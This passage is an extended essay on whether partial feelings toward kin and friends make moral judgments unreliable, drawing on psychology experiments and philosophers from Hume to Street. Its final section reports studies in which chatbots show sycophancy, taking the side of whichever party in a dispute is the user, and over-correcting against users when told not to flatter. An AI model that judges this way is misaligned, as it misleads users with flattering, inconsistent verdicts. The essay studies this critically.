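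The biologist William Hamilton's theory of kin selection makes sense of their choice. Full brothers share half their genes on average, so saving a net four brothers counts for as much, in evolutionary terms, as saving two copies of oneself, while saving a net four strangers counts for almost nothing. Participants' affection for their brothers therefore seems to have worked against the rule, so it is hard to see the rule as a product of that affection.

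This supports DeScioli and Kurzban's claim that moral judgment is separate from altruism, but it does not show that moral judgment evolved for choosing sides. It is also weak evidence on whether disapproval is impartial. The participants said what they would do, and they may have thought it wrong, or they may have believed that brothers can expect sacrifices of each other that nobody may impose on strangers. To study disapproval, researchers would have to describe another man who kills one of his own brothers to save five, and ask both strangers and family members how wrong it was.

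### Being a partner worth choosing

Baumard, André and Sperber (2013), in *A mutualistic approach to morality*, argue that fairness evolved because people could choose whom to cooperate with. Suppose two people who contribute equally can earn 100 euros by working together, and either could easily find another partner. If one insists on keeping 70 euros, the other will leave him for someone who offers an equal share. Someone who offers his partner 70 euros will never lack partners but will earn less than he could. People who split the money equally do best in the long run. By the same reasoning, when one partner contributes more, people do best by giving that partner a larger share.

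People who are fair only when it benefits them may be found out, so the safest way to seem fair is to care about fairness. On this account, people can be sincerely impartial. We care more about relatives and friends the closer they are to us, but what counts as a fair share depends on what each partner contributed, not on how fond we are of them.

The partner-choice account makes different predictions about partial disapproval. An observer who excuses a cheat because he is her friend shows everyone else how she might treat them in a dispute with one of her friends, which gives them a reason to avoid her. She risks less, and so can be more partial, if she seldom deals with outsiders or if they have nobody else to turn to. Her friends may also value her loyalty. People often think better of someone who favours those close to him than of someone who acts impartially, which suggests that partner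 choice can encourage partiality as well as fairness.

The theories also disagree about which rules people will apply impartially. According to DeScioli, bystanders can coordinate on almost any rule they share. A rule against stealing would work as well as a rule against refusing to share, even though the two could condemn opposite sides in the same dispute. In Baumard and colleagues' theory, partner choice should favour rules that make cooperation worthwhile for everyone involved. DeScioli's theory therefore better explains why people condemn blasphemy or lending at interest, while Baumard and colleagues' better explains why people care so much about equal or proportionate shares.

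DeScioli's objection to cooperative theories is that people punish to give offenders what they deserve, whereas a motive that evolved to support cooperation should aim at deterrence. This objection is not very strong. If Robert Frank is right about revenge, people may punish for retribution because their ancestors' retribution deterred cheats.

Researchers could compare the theories by asking people to judge a friend in public, while varying how many bystanders had already condemned him and how easily the participants' own partners could replace them. If participants judged the friend more harshly when more bystanders had condemned him, that would support the side-taking theory, although they might only be conforming. If they judged him more harshly when their partners could easily replace them, that would support partner choice. Both theories could be true, since people may claim to be impartial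 because they need supporters, and some may mean it because they also need partners.

### Does the impartial response come before the excuse?

An observer may sincerely believe in an impartial rule and still make exceptions to it. In 2007 experiments by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, participants had to divide two tasks, one short and pleasant and the other long and tedious, between themselves and another person. They could let a computer assign the tasks at random, but most took the pleasant one. They rated their choice as fairer than observers rated the same choice when a stranger made it. Observers were similarly lenient when the selfish person belonged to their own group, even though the researchers had formed the groups on trivial grounds.

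In 2008, Valdesolo and DeSteno had some participants remember a string of digits while they rated how fair they had been. Northeastern University, where the two worked, reports that participants normally judged their own selfish choice more leniently than the same choice by someone else, but that the difference disappeared during the memory task. The researchers concluded that we are just as sensitive to our own wrongs as to other people's, but excuse our own by reasoning about them afterwards.

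If they are right, the first response is impartial and thinking corrupts it. Hume and Smith would have expected the opposite, since both thought our feelings are biased until we reflect. In *Working to Ignore Our Vice*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2008) suspected that reflection sometimes leads people to act better and sometimes only helps them to rationalise. He had once thought it improved people overall, but what he learned about the conduct of ethics professors made him doubt this.

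The finding about groups has not held up well. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment online with 610 Americans in arbitrary groups and ran a version with 606 Democrats and Republicans. They did not reproduce the original results, and FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their study as a failed replication. However, participants in the arbitrary groups did favour their own side, and Democrats and Republicans were hostile to the opposing party. The political result resembles what Loustau and colleagues found about opponents on abortion.

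A more recent experiment supports the claim that people stop excusing themselves under mental load. In *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025), 150 Chinese students rated how acceptable one offence was if they committed it, and how acceptable another was if someone else did. The difference between the two ratings measured their double standard. It averaged 0.50 points for students who had memorised easy strings such as 3333333, and 0.03 for those given hard ones such as f594jn8.

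The two groups differed by about 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect for such a mild distraction. The students who had memorised hard strings rated the interference with their reading at only 2.9 out of 7, compared with 2.1 for the others. Each group had about fifty students, so the true effect may well be much smaller.

Some of the other results point the opposite way. A third group had first done a tiring task in which they identified the colour of a word's letters and ignored the colour it named. This should also have made careful thought harder, but these students had a double standard of 1.01 points, twice that of the students with easy strings. In a later study, both the tiring task and the hard strings increased the double standard among students who were in a bad mood. People who have just done something wrong are probably seldom in a neutral mood, so it is hard to say which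 result would apply to them.

Memory tasks may also make ratings more equal without making anyone more impartial. A distracted student might hardly notice whether a story was about herself or someone else, and so give similar ratings. The researchers could have checked this by asking the students afterwards who had committed each offence.

Studies of behaviour do not settle the matter. In *Limited capacity to lie*, Van ’t Veer, Stel and van Beest (2014) had 173 people roll a die in private and report the results for money, some of them under mental load. They expected load to make people more honest because lying takes more thought than telling the truth. But *Morality in the time of cognitive famine* (Mitkidis, Lindeløv and colleagues, 2022) describes the wider evidence on whether intuition or reflection makes people behave better towards others as contradictory.

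Even if people need time to excuse themselves, they may not need it to excuse a relative. Affection can soften anger at once, so a sister may never feel resentment towards her brother that she would have to reason away. To test this, researchers would have to distract people while they judged offences by friends and strangers. If distracted people were still more lenient towards friends, that leniency would probably be part of their first response.

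### Changing what the observer considers

Changing how people think about a case is a more practical way to make them fairer than distracting them. Self-distancing, for example, made people more willing to tell the police about a friend's serious offence. Another method uses the veil of ignorance, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous. People ask themselves what they would choose if they didn't know which of those affected they would turn out to be.

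In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019), Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested this method in seven experiments with 6,261 people. In one dilemma, five people will die unless someone pushes a sixth in front of a trolley. A person with an equal chance of being any of the six has a five-in-six chance of surviving if someone pushes and a one-in-six chance if nobody does. Participants who first considered a dilemma this way were more likely to choose the option that helped more people when they then judged the ordinary version. The same was true of a medical dilemma, a policy for self-driving cars and a real donation to charity. The researchers found that simply taking other people's perspectives did not explain the effect.

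These experiments measured support for the greater good, which an impartial person may reject. For example, someone who would never push anyone, friend or stranger, passes the relationship-change test. Participants did not judge a friend's wrongdoing in any of the tasks, so the experiments do not show that the veil makes people less lenient towards friends.

It is also unclear what the observer of a theft would learn from the method. If she might turn out to be either the thief or the shop owner, she has reason to want both mild punishments and safe shops. This may help her choose a penalty, but not decide how wrong the theft was. Hume's general point of view relies on the observer's sympathy with the people involved, not on what she would want for herself.

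To correct for personal ties, it might be better to hide only those ties. The observer could read an account of the theft without names, decide how wrong it was, and then learn that the thief was her brother. She could still change her mind, but she would have to explain why. Universities take a similar precaution when they mark examinations anonymously. This works only if the details do not reveal who the person is, and relatives can usually recognise each other from such details.

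An audience may also help. In *Effects of the Presence and Behavior of In-Group and Out-Group Strangers*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2020) compared what participants said they would donate with what they gave. When strangers from their own group were present, the two amounts did not reliably differ, and these strangers reduced hypocrisy more than strangers from another group did. This makes sense if people care most about those who might support them in a dispute or choose them as partners.

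However, the participants were keeping to their own stated standards, not judging anyone else. An audience from the observer's own group might make her stricter with herself but no fairer to outsiders. On the side-taking theory, a mixed audience should do more to make her impartial. If a thief's sister has to defend her verdict to the shop owner's friends as well as to her own family, she has a reason to look for a verdict that both groups could accept.

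## What partial feeling implies for the reliability of moral judgment

Nameless case reports and mixed audiences are worth the trouble only if partial judgments are worse than impartial ones. One argument that they are worse runs as follows:

1. When an observer calls an act wrong, she expresses disapproval.
2. She also claims that her verdict does not depend on her ties to the people involved.
3. Her disapproval does vary with those ties.
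4. Her moral judgments are therefore often unreliable.

### Testing the premises

In Westermarck's theory, a woman who judges her brother's theft to be wrong expresses disapproval only if "disapproval" means a tendency to feel an emotion rather than a passing feeling. Westermarck notes that we are more indignant at an injury we witness than at one we read about in a newspaper, yet admit that both are equally bad. He thinks we rate acts by the emotion they tend to arouse in exactly similar circumstances. If those circumstances include the observer's ties, the woman should rate her brother's theft by the anger she would feel if a stranger had committed it. Evidence that she is less angry with her brother would then not show that her verdict is partial.

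However, the argument does not need this premise. If her verdict changes when only her ties change, it is partial whether it came from anger or from reasoning. A rationalist who thinks her verdict came from classifying the theft as borrowing still has to explain why it changed with her ties.

People who call an act wrong without qualification claim to judge independently. An observer who adds that she is probably too soft on her brother withdraws that claim and gives her listeners a reason to discount what she says.

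The experiments show that reporting varies a good deal with the observer's ties and that judgments of wrongness vary less. In the invented ratings, the observer gave a stranger's theft 70 points out of 100 and her friend's 55, so she condemned both. Her leniency matters more when she compares acts. If she gives a smaller theft by another stranger 60 points, she ranks it as worse than her friend's, although she would have ranked it as less bad if strangers had committed both. A bias of 15 points can reverse her ranking only when the two acts would otherwise be less than 15 points apart. Partiality makes her unreliable about close comparisons and borderline cases, but has little effect on whether she condemns a serious wrong.

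How often this happens depends on which acts people judge. Much of what they judge in daily life is minor wrongdoing by friends and relatives, and a little leniency can lead them to see a minor offence as no offence at all.

### Reliable by what standard?

We also have to decide what a reliable judgment should get right. One standard is the observer's own claim about what influenced her. If friendship alone lowers her rating of the theft from 70 to 55, her claim that friendship made no difference is false, and we can tell this without a theory of moral truth. She may still be right about the theft, just as a referee who favours the home team may award it a penalty that the rules required.

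Another standard of reliability is agreement among observers. In the invented example, the thief's friend rates the theft 55 and the owner's friend rates it 82. Their average is 68.5, close to the 70 given by someone who knows neither man. Partial observers can therefore be reliable as a group when their ties bias them in opposite directions. If all of them are friends of the thief, they may agree on 55, but their agreement is not evidence of impartiality.

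Roger Crisp (2025) argues in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that philosophers should suspend judgment when they know that their equals disagree with them. This argument has less force when partiality explains the disagreement. If the thief's sister finds the theft trivial and ten strangers find it serious, the strangers have a reason not to treat her as their equal in this case, and she has the same reason to doubt her own judgment.

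The most demanding standard is truth that does not depend on anyone's feelings. If there is such a truth about how wrong the theft was, ratings of 70 and 55 cannot both be exactly right, unless the observer's friendship with the thief itself makes the theft less wrong. Plausibly it does not, because the thief wronged the shop owner, who has nothing to do with their friendship. An experiment cannot establish this, however, since it can show only that a tie changes a verdict, not that it ought to make no difference. Even if the friendship does not make the theft less wrong, we still would not know which rating is closer to the truth.

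The philosopher Selim Berker made a similar point in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009), criticising attempts by Joshua Greene and Peter Singer to discredit some moral intuitions by examining their causes. People object more to pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others than to killing him from a distance for the same purpose. Greene and Singer attributed the difference to an emotional response to harm at close quarters, and thought that closeness had no moral importance. Berker replied that their argument depended mainly on this last claim, which was itself a moral intuition and not a discovery about the brain.

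### Westermarck's relativism

Westermarck thought there was no independent moral truth that our judgments could get wrong. He argued that objectivity cannot come from an emotion, because only the belief behind an emotion can be true or false. If a man is afraid because he mistakes a shadow for a ghost, his belief is false, but his fear is neither true nor false. Someone who thinks our feelings can detect moral facts would reject this argument, but Westermarck had another, based on disagreement.

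Westermarck admitted that most moral disagreement proves nothing about objectivity. People who killed their aged parents or sacrificed human beings often lived in harsher conditions or held different beliefs about gods and spirits, and better knowledge might have changed their minds. But people who know the same facts still differ in how far their affection extends and how strong it is, and Westermarck thought nothing could make these feelings uniform. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick once told him that everyone would agree if their moral consciousness were sufficiently developed, but Westermarck suspected that "sufficiently developed" only meant agreeing with the speaker.

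Partiality is therefore part of Westermarck's case for relativism. But a believer in moral truth can explain disagreement that comes from partiality more easily than any other kind. If a thief's sister excuses his theft because she loves him, and a stranger condemns it, we normally conclude that she is biased, not that there is no fact about whether it was wrong. Westermarck could reply that we call her biased because she and the stranger accept the same rule against stealing, whereas people who disagree about whether outsiders matter at all may share no such rule.

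He did not think relativism obliged him to tolerate everything. He judged other people by his own moral feelings, and believed he could no more choose those feelings than choose not to feel pain when burned. He hoped that relativism would improve people's judgment. If they traced their opinions to their sources, they would find that many came from ignorance, superstition or mere dislike, and would give them up.

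It is harder to see why a relativist should discount a moral judgment that rests on dislike than why someone would abandon one that rests on a false belief, since the relativist thinks every moral judgment ultimately rests on some emotion. He can say that people who reflect will no longer feel the same disapproval, but this is a prediction about people, and some may still disapprove after reflecting.

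### Did affection or reason widen moral concern?

Westermarck's main example of disagreement that knowledge cannot remove was the treatment of outsiders. He observed that small tribal societies forbid killing and theft much as nations do, but usually only among their own members. Athens punished intentional killing with death if the victim was a citizen and with exile if not. Churches along the Baltic coast once prayed for many shipwrecks, when people on shore could keep what they seized from the survivors.

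Later moralists in China, India, Greece and Rome preached goodwill towards everyone. Westermarck attributed this to the growth of societies and more peaceful contact between them. He argued that when people met foreigners and found they had much in common, their affection widened, and their moral rules then widened too. McDougall, the psychologist who had criticised his account of the moral emotions, objected that nationalism had grown stronger just as communications improved. Westermarck replied in 1932 that contact could strengthen prejudice or weaken it, and that modern nationalism was still mild compared with how earlier ages had treated foreigners. Events in the following years made this reply much less reassuring.

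Westermarck did not think that religion or philosophy was the main cause of wider moral concern. Religion extended concern to fellow believers but gave people a new reason to mistreat everyone else. When medieval rulers and Church councils tried to stop the robbing of shipwrecked people, for instance, they left infidels unprotected. The Stoics argued that because all human beings share reason, they share a law and are therefore citizens of one state. But Westermarck pointed out that Alexander's empire had already brought many peoples under one government and one culture, and that the founder of Stoicism was himself only half Greek.

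Peter Singer gave reason a much larger role in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He agreed that altruism began with relatives and with people who could return a favour. But members of a group have to justify their conduct to each other, and since nobody else will accept "it benefits me", they need reasons that a disinterested member could accept. Singer thought that such reasoning leads people further than they intended to go, much as counting led to mathematics that the first people to count could not have imagined. Once I accept that my interests count for no more than my neighbour's, I can ask why my village's interests should count for more than those of the next village, and then why human interests should count for more than those of other animals.

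Singer's move from my neighbour to the next village needs further support. I can consistently favour my own village if I allow the people of the next village to favour theirs. To rule this out, Singer has to assume that belonging to a village makes no moral difference. Westermarck would say that people accept this assumption only if they already feel some sympathy for outsiders, and that without it they would hardly raise the question.

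But Westermarck's history does not show that sympathy always came first. He attributed growing concern for animals partly to reflection, which gave people a more vivid idea of their suffering, and partly to the theory that humans are related to animals. He also complained that the same people who called the vivisector a coward admired the sportsman, who hurt animals for amusement. Someone who gives up hunting after noticing this inconsistency has changed her mind by reasoning, even if her reasoning began with sympathy for laboratory animals.

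The two accounts imply different things about how reliable people's moral judgments can become. If Westermarck is right, people become fairer mainly by caring about more people, and they will go on judging wrongs done to anyone else by a different standard. He expected our duties to mankind to remain mostly prohibitions and never to replace our duties to smaller groups. If Singer is right, people can correct for their ties without first coming to care about everyone.

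### Debunking arguments from evolution

A debunking argument challenges a belief by showing that its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species does grow wild there, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it.

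Joyce argued in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) that we have an inborn capacity for moral thought because it helped our ancestors cooperate, and that this explains why we have moral beliefs without assuming that any of them is true. According to Kauppinen, Joyce still recommends that we pretend morality is real.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Sharon Street (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good or right do not depend on our attitudes. She begins with judgments that most people share, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Ancestors who felt the opposite would have left fewer descendants. She then asks how natural selection could be related to the truths that realists believe in. If it is unrelated to them, relying on evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and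 tides steer the boat, and we could reach the truth only by luck.

Realists could reply that natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. A simpler one is that certain judgments made our ancestors behave in ways that helped them reproduce, much as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation works whether or not the judgments are true. But Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to a link between moral attitudes and moral facts all fail.

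Realists may also say that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street replies that we can only judge some of our values by others, and if natural selection distorted them all, reflection will not get us any closer to the truth. She finds it far-fetched to conclude that we know nothing about value, so she rejects realism instead. If values depend on our attitudes, there is no independent truth that natural selection could have led us away from. She acknowledges that her evolutionary premises are speculative.

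Street's argument is about beliefs that a stranger can hold about other people's families, such as the belief that parents owe more to their own children. The observer who is lenient towards her brother has a different problem. We can discover what makes her lenient by changing her ties and nothing else, without speculating about our ancestors. And she already accepts a standard by which the leniency is a mistake, because she claims that her verdict does not depend on those ties. The argument against her leniency is also a debunking argument, but it applies only to some of her judgments.

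Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) also tried to debunk some moral beliefs and spare others, in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They began with what Sidgwick called the dualism of practical reason. He could not show that it is more rational to promote everyone's good than to promote only one's own. De Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution explains why we favour ourselves and our relatives, which undermines our intuitions that we should. But they said it does not explain the belief that one person's good matters no more than another's, because caring equally about strangers would not have helped our ancestors. They thought we can know this principle through reason, which evolved because it was useful in general but also lets us grasp truths that have no survival value.

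Sidgwick had prepared the way for this argument. As Crisp reports, Darwin suggested that if we resembled bees, mothers would think they ought to kill their fertile daughters. Sidgwick replied that this might cast doubt on common moral rules, but not on the abstract principle of utilitarianism.

If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, favouring people close to us has no intuitive support, and partial judgment is also unreliable about moral truths that do not depend on feeling. Guy Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects that their argument would also deprive them of beliefs they need. The principle that everyone's good matters equally does not specify what is good for anyone. To apply it, we need beliefs such as that suffering is bad, and few beliefs about value have a more obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that disliked the pain of injury would have avoided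 it and left more descendants. So if an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that reason independently confirms that suffering is bad, or that we may rely on our firmest convictions. But a defender of partiality can say the same about what parents owe their children. If they gave up realism instead, the debunking argument would lose its force against both beliefs. Kahane had raised the general problem earlier, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). He argued that such arguments threaten only people who believe in objective values, and that those who use them against selected beliefs will find it hard to keep them from threatening other beliefs too. He also stresses that these arguments can show only that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false.

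Crisp now has some sympathy with de Lazari-Radek and Singer. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants throw away something valuable for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give their own interests no extra weight. He finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the inhabitants of the first planet. But he thinks that a belief in special duties to relatives can resist debunking as well as de Lazari-Radek and Singer's principle can. Sidgwick did not find it self-evident that parents have a greater duty to their own children than to other people whose happiness depends on them just as much. Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality.

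But Kahane's objection does not help the lenient observer. Even if suffering is bad and we do have special duties to our families, her brother's theft may still be just as wrong as anyone else's.

### Should a good friend judge more kindly?

Some philosophers would say the observer should not always try to be impartial. In *Moral Luck* (1981), Bernard Williams argued that people's deepest commitments, including their attachments to particular people, give them a reason to go on living, and that it is unreasonable to demand that they simply set these aside for the sake of morality. In his best-known example, a man can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams thought that if the man is motivated both by the fact that she is his wife and by the thought that morality permits saving one's wife in such a situation, he has had one thought too many.

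This is a strong defence of what people do for those they love and of their reasons for doing it. It does not follow that they should judge wrongdoing more mildly. The husband does not have to believe the other deaths matter less. A sister may stand by her brother because she loves him, without consulting any principle, and still know exactly what he did to the shop owner.

Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud go further and argue that friendship affects what we ought to believe. In *Friendship and Belief* (2004), Keller imagines a woman whose friend is about to read his poems at a café where the poetry is usually bad. Keller thinks a good friend would expect the poems to have some merit, even if a detached listener with the same evidence would not. In *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006), Stroud argues that a good friend who hears that her friend has behaved badly examines the report more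 critically, and looks harder for innocent explanations, than she would if it concerned a stranger. If she has to accept the report, she tries to interpret what he did in a way that fits her good opinion of him. Someone who weighed the evidence with a stranger's detachment might therefore fail him as a friend.

If Keller and Stroud are right, a friend's leniency can be part of what makes her a good friend. But their claim is mainly about how she interprets evidence. In the theft example, the observer already knows that her brother took the money and why, so she can be more charitable only by judging those facts more leniently. Neither the poems nor the unconfirmed report shows that friendship requires her to think a friend's proven theft from a third party is less wrong.

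Keller and Stroud's view does not make friends reliable judges, even when the facts are unclear. The owner's friend will question the thief's excuses as carefully as the thief's friend questions the accusation, so both can be good friends and still reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Keller and Stroud recognise that what friendship requires may conflict with ordinary standards for belief. One can therefore accept their view and still want to exclude the thief's friends from the jury.

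We may often be too quick to blame a stranger's character for what he did under pressure, which would make the friend's charitable interpretation more accurate. But that is a reason to be more charitable to strangers as well. If a desperate thief's act deserves a rating of 55 rather than 70, it deserves 55 whether or not the observer is fond of him.

Treating someone close to us leniently is easier to defend than judging their act less wrong. The observer can forgive her brother for embarrassing her, visit him in prison and leave it to others to reproach him, while still thinking his theft as wrong as a stranger's. Many people seem to recognise this difference, since they expect to protect a friend more than they think they should.

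### What different theories can conclude

Hume, Smith and Kauppinen can accept that disapproval is often partial without becoming sceptics, because none of them treats an uncorrected feeling as the standard. If the observer knows that she tends to be lenient towards friends, she can allow for it, as a surveyor allows for an instrument that reads low. Street's dilemma also threatens them less if they do not believe in moral truths independent of all feeling. But they have to show that people can make the correction, and the evidence that they can is still limited. The sympathies we use to correct one bias may themselves be biased. For instance, an observer may overcome her preference for her brother by thinking about the shop owner, and still feel less for the owner than she would if he were her compatriot.

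Westermarck and Prinz rely on the feelings people actually tend to have, so they cannot say that the observer has misjudged the theft itself. If her judgment is true whenever she has the tendency it expresses, her mild verdict can be as true for her as a severe one is for a stranger. Her mistake is about herself, since she thinks her tie to the thief did not affect her verdict. Once she admits that it did, she can keep the verdict, but on Westermarck's definition she can no longer claim that it is wholly moral. She and the stranger can still criticise each other's verdicts on the basis of their own feelings.

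People's verdicts vary with their ties, as their feelings do, and people can use reasoning to excuse a friend as well as to correct their own leniency. So rationalists who take partial feeling as confirmation that feelings distort moral judgment still have to say which kind of reasoning we should trust. If they appeal to self-evident principles, they face the disagreement among philosophers that led Crisp to suspend judgment. A test of consistency like Kant's may not be enough either, since a rule that lets everyone excuse their own brothers could pass it. Rationalists would need a further argument to show why the shop owner could reasonably object to that rule.

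## Human moral judgment as a source of values for AI systems

AI developers cannot wait for philosophers to agree on which moral judgments to trust. A chatbot that answers questions about quarrels and crimes gives moral verdicts, which its developers have shaped using particular people's judgments. If those people's disapproval varies with their ties to the people involved, the chatbot's verdicts may be partial too. Dale and Saad distinguish the technical problem of making an AI system act on an intended set of values from the normative problem of choosing those values, or the alignment target. Partiality affects both, because a developer might choose a biased target, or choose a fair one and then train the system on biased examples.

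### Where human judgment enters

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which developers first train to predict the next word in a large amount of text. Much of this text contains moral judgments, and many of the people who wrote it had a side. Someone who posts online about a quarrel has usually taken part in it, and newspapers tend to give more space to crimes against their readers' compatriots. A model trained on such text may learn whom people condemn as well as what they condemn. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites research in which American and Chinese models reflected values associated with their own countries, though the text may not have been the only cause.

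Developers then pay people to choose the better of two answers from the model, and adjust the model to give more answers of the kind these raters prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dale and Saad explain that the method is attractive because it is often easier to evaluate something than to do it. In one experiment, a system learned to do a backflip from about a thousand judgments about which of two attempts looked more like one. But people agree much more about what a backflip looks like than about who was right in a quarrel.

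Raters rarely know the people in a scenario, so friendship and kinship can hardly affect their choices. But raters may share a nationality, a religion or a political cause with the wrongdoer or the victim. Loustau and colleagues' experiment on abortion showed that a political cause can affect how readily people punish strangers.

Developers also write down how they want a model to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Both companies instruct their models not to flatter users or agree with them just to please them. General principles like this do not mention anyone's friends, but the people who write them may choose principles that suit people like themselves. A model can also apply a fair principle with a bias, as Hooker's Ivan did when he counted strength for more than planning. Some developers have one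 model judge another model's answers, so a bias in the first can spread to the second.

Finally, developers can ask the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about a thousand Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. People who vote on a general principle usually don't know which disputes it will settle, so they have little opportunity to favour their friends. But a national panel excludes the foreigners whom the model's answers will affect, and its members might still readily agree on a rule that favours their own country.

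### What averaging can and cannot remove

Developers can reduce some of this partiality by employing more raters. Suppose that a foreign visitor takes three hundred euros from a shop till, and that people with no relevant ties rate the theft at 70 out of 100. Four raters from the shop owner's country are all 8 points harsher on foreigners. Each also has a personal bias. These numbers are invented:

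| Rater | Personal bias | Shared bias | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves once robbed her | +12 | +8 | 90 |
| Her brother has a conviction for theft | −12 | +8 | 66 |
| He owns a shop | +5 | +8 | 83 |
| He once worked for a cruel shop owner | −5 | +8 | 73 |

The average is 78. The personal biases cancel out, but the shared bias remains in full.

In general, let t be the rating that people without the relevant ties would give, s the bias that all the raters share, and eᵢ the personal bias of rater i. The average of n ratings is then:

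t + s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n

If the personal biases are independent and average zero in the population, the last term tends to shrink as n grows. If their standard deviation is 12 points, the term is typically about 6 points with four raters and 0.6 with four hundred. But s is 8 points in both cases. Four hundred raters would therefore give a very stable average of about 78, and a developer could easily mistake that stability for accuracy.

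Raters from the visitor's country might be 8 points too lenient. The two national biases would cancel out if these raters made up half of the group, but if they made up a tenth of it, the average would still be 76.4. A panel that represents a country's population accurately can therefore reproduce the majority's bias against a minority almost in full. To correct it, the developer has to know which ties matter and give the smaller group more weight than its share of the population.

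### Siding with the user

Most people like to hear that they are right, so raters and users probably both prefer answers that take their side. Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel is usually one of the parties. If the model judges that person more mildly than it would if the opponent had asked, its verdict depends on its relationship to the user, even though it has no friends or relatives.

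Averaging users' preferences may not remove this bias, even when their interests are opposed. Suppose the thief and the shop owner both ask a chatbot about the theft, and each prefers an answer in his own favour. Taken together, their preferences favour neither man, but a model trained on them can satisfy both by siding with whoever is asking.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the human preference datasets that developers use for training reward this kind of behaviour. They also introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for it. Some of the tests use posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They took the most popular reply as the human verdict. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five models from Meta and Mistral. On average, these models cleared the writer in 42 per cent of the cases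 where the human verdict was against him. In a separate study of 11 models, Cheng (2025) found that the models affirmed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did.

These results show that the models were lenient, but they might have been equally lenient towards anyone. A later version of ELEPHANT therefore included conflicts told from both sides. Cheng and colleagues found that, in 48 per cent of cases, the 11 models they tested affirmed whichever side the user took.

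Klem and Peters repeated this test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. They used both the interface that programmers use and the chat sites that most of the public uses. The table shows how often each model cleared both narrators:

| Model | Programmers' interface | Chat site |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
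| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the models cleared both narrators about twice as often on the chat site. Klem and Peters suggest that companies give their chat sites extra instructions to be warm and supportive, although they could not test this. Instructions can have this effect. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a model cleared both sides in 19 per cent of 1,591 pairs with an objective persona, 25 per cent with its ordinary persona and 63 per cent with a strongly sycophantic one.

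Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's chat site may have been more consistent because Chinese culture emphasizes social harmony. This explanation is not convincing, because the same company provides both versions, so its culture should have influenced both.

Klem and Peters also say that a model can favour both narrators only by making inconsistent judgments. However, the models had to judge whether the narrator was at fault, and could not answer that nobody was. A model that judges both people in a quarrel to have behaved acceptably would clear both narrators without favouring either. DeepSeek's 82 per cent may partly reflect such leniency. Retelling a story from the other side also changes its emphasis, which might lead a fair judge to a different verdict. *FIGS* (2026) nevertheless describes the paired stories as a more direct test of favouring the user than ELEPHANT's other measures,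 which can count mere warmth as sycophancy.

Christian and Mazor (2026) avoided both problems in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes about matters such as dirty dishes, overhanging trees and inheritances. The model always read both sides' full accounts and had to choose between them. The researchers changed only which account they labelled as the user's and which came first. This is very close to the relationship-change test, with the model as the observer.

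Both models tested, GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, favoured the user on average. Qwen did so in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 was biased against the user in a minority of them. When an account was presented as the user's, the average shift in GPT-4.1's preference corresponded to multiplying the odds of siding with it by more than ten thousand. Models often express near-certainty, so even a shift of that size need not reverse a verdict if the model strongly favoured the other side to begin with.

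When the researchers told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against users on average. A user who asked for an honest opinion could receive a verdict that was unfair to him. Christian and Mazor point out that unfairness to one user does not make up for favouring another, even if bias for and against users cancels out over many conversations.

### Judging as if one did not know

Hume and Smith asked people to correct their feelings by imagining how they would judge from another position. Christian and Mazor tested whether models can do something similar. In addition to the disputes, they used 65 decisions about people, such as whether to approve someone's loan, and compared the models' answers with and without information about race and gender. This information considerably changed both models' answers. Christian and Mazor also asked the models to estimate what they would have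 decided without it. These estimates were even further from the models' actual answers without the information than their answers with it had been. For GPT-4.1, the average distance more than doubled.

Both models also remained biased in favour of Black people after the researchers told them to ignore race. Prejudice in the training text would not obviously produce this bias. The developers' attempts to prevent discrimination may have gone too far, but the experiment was not designed to find the cause.

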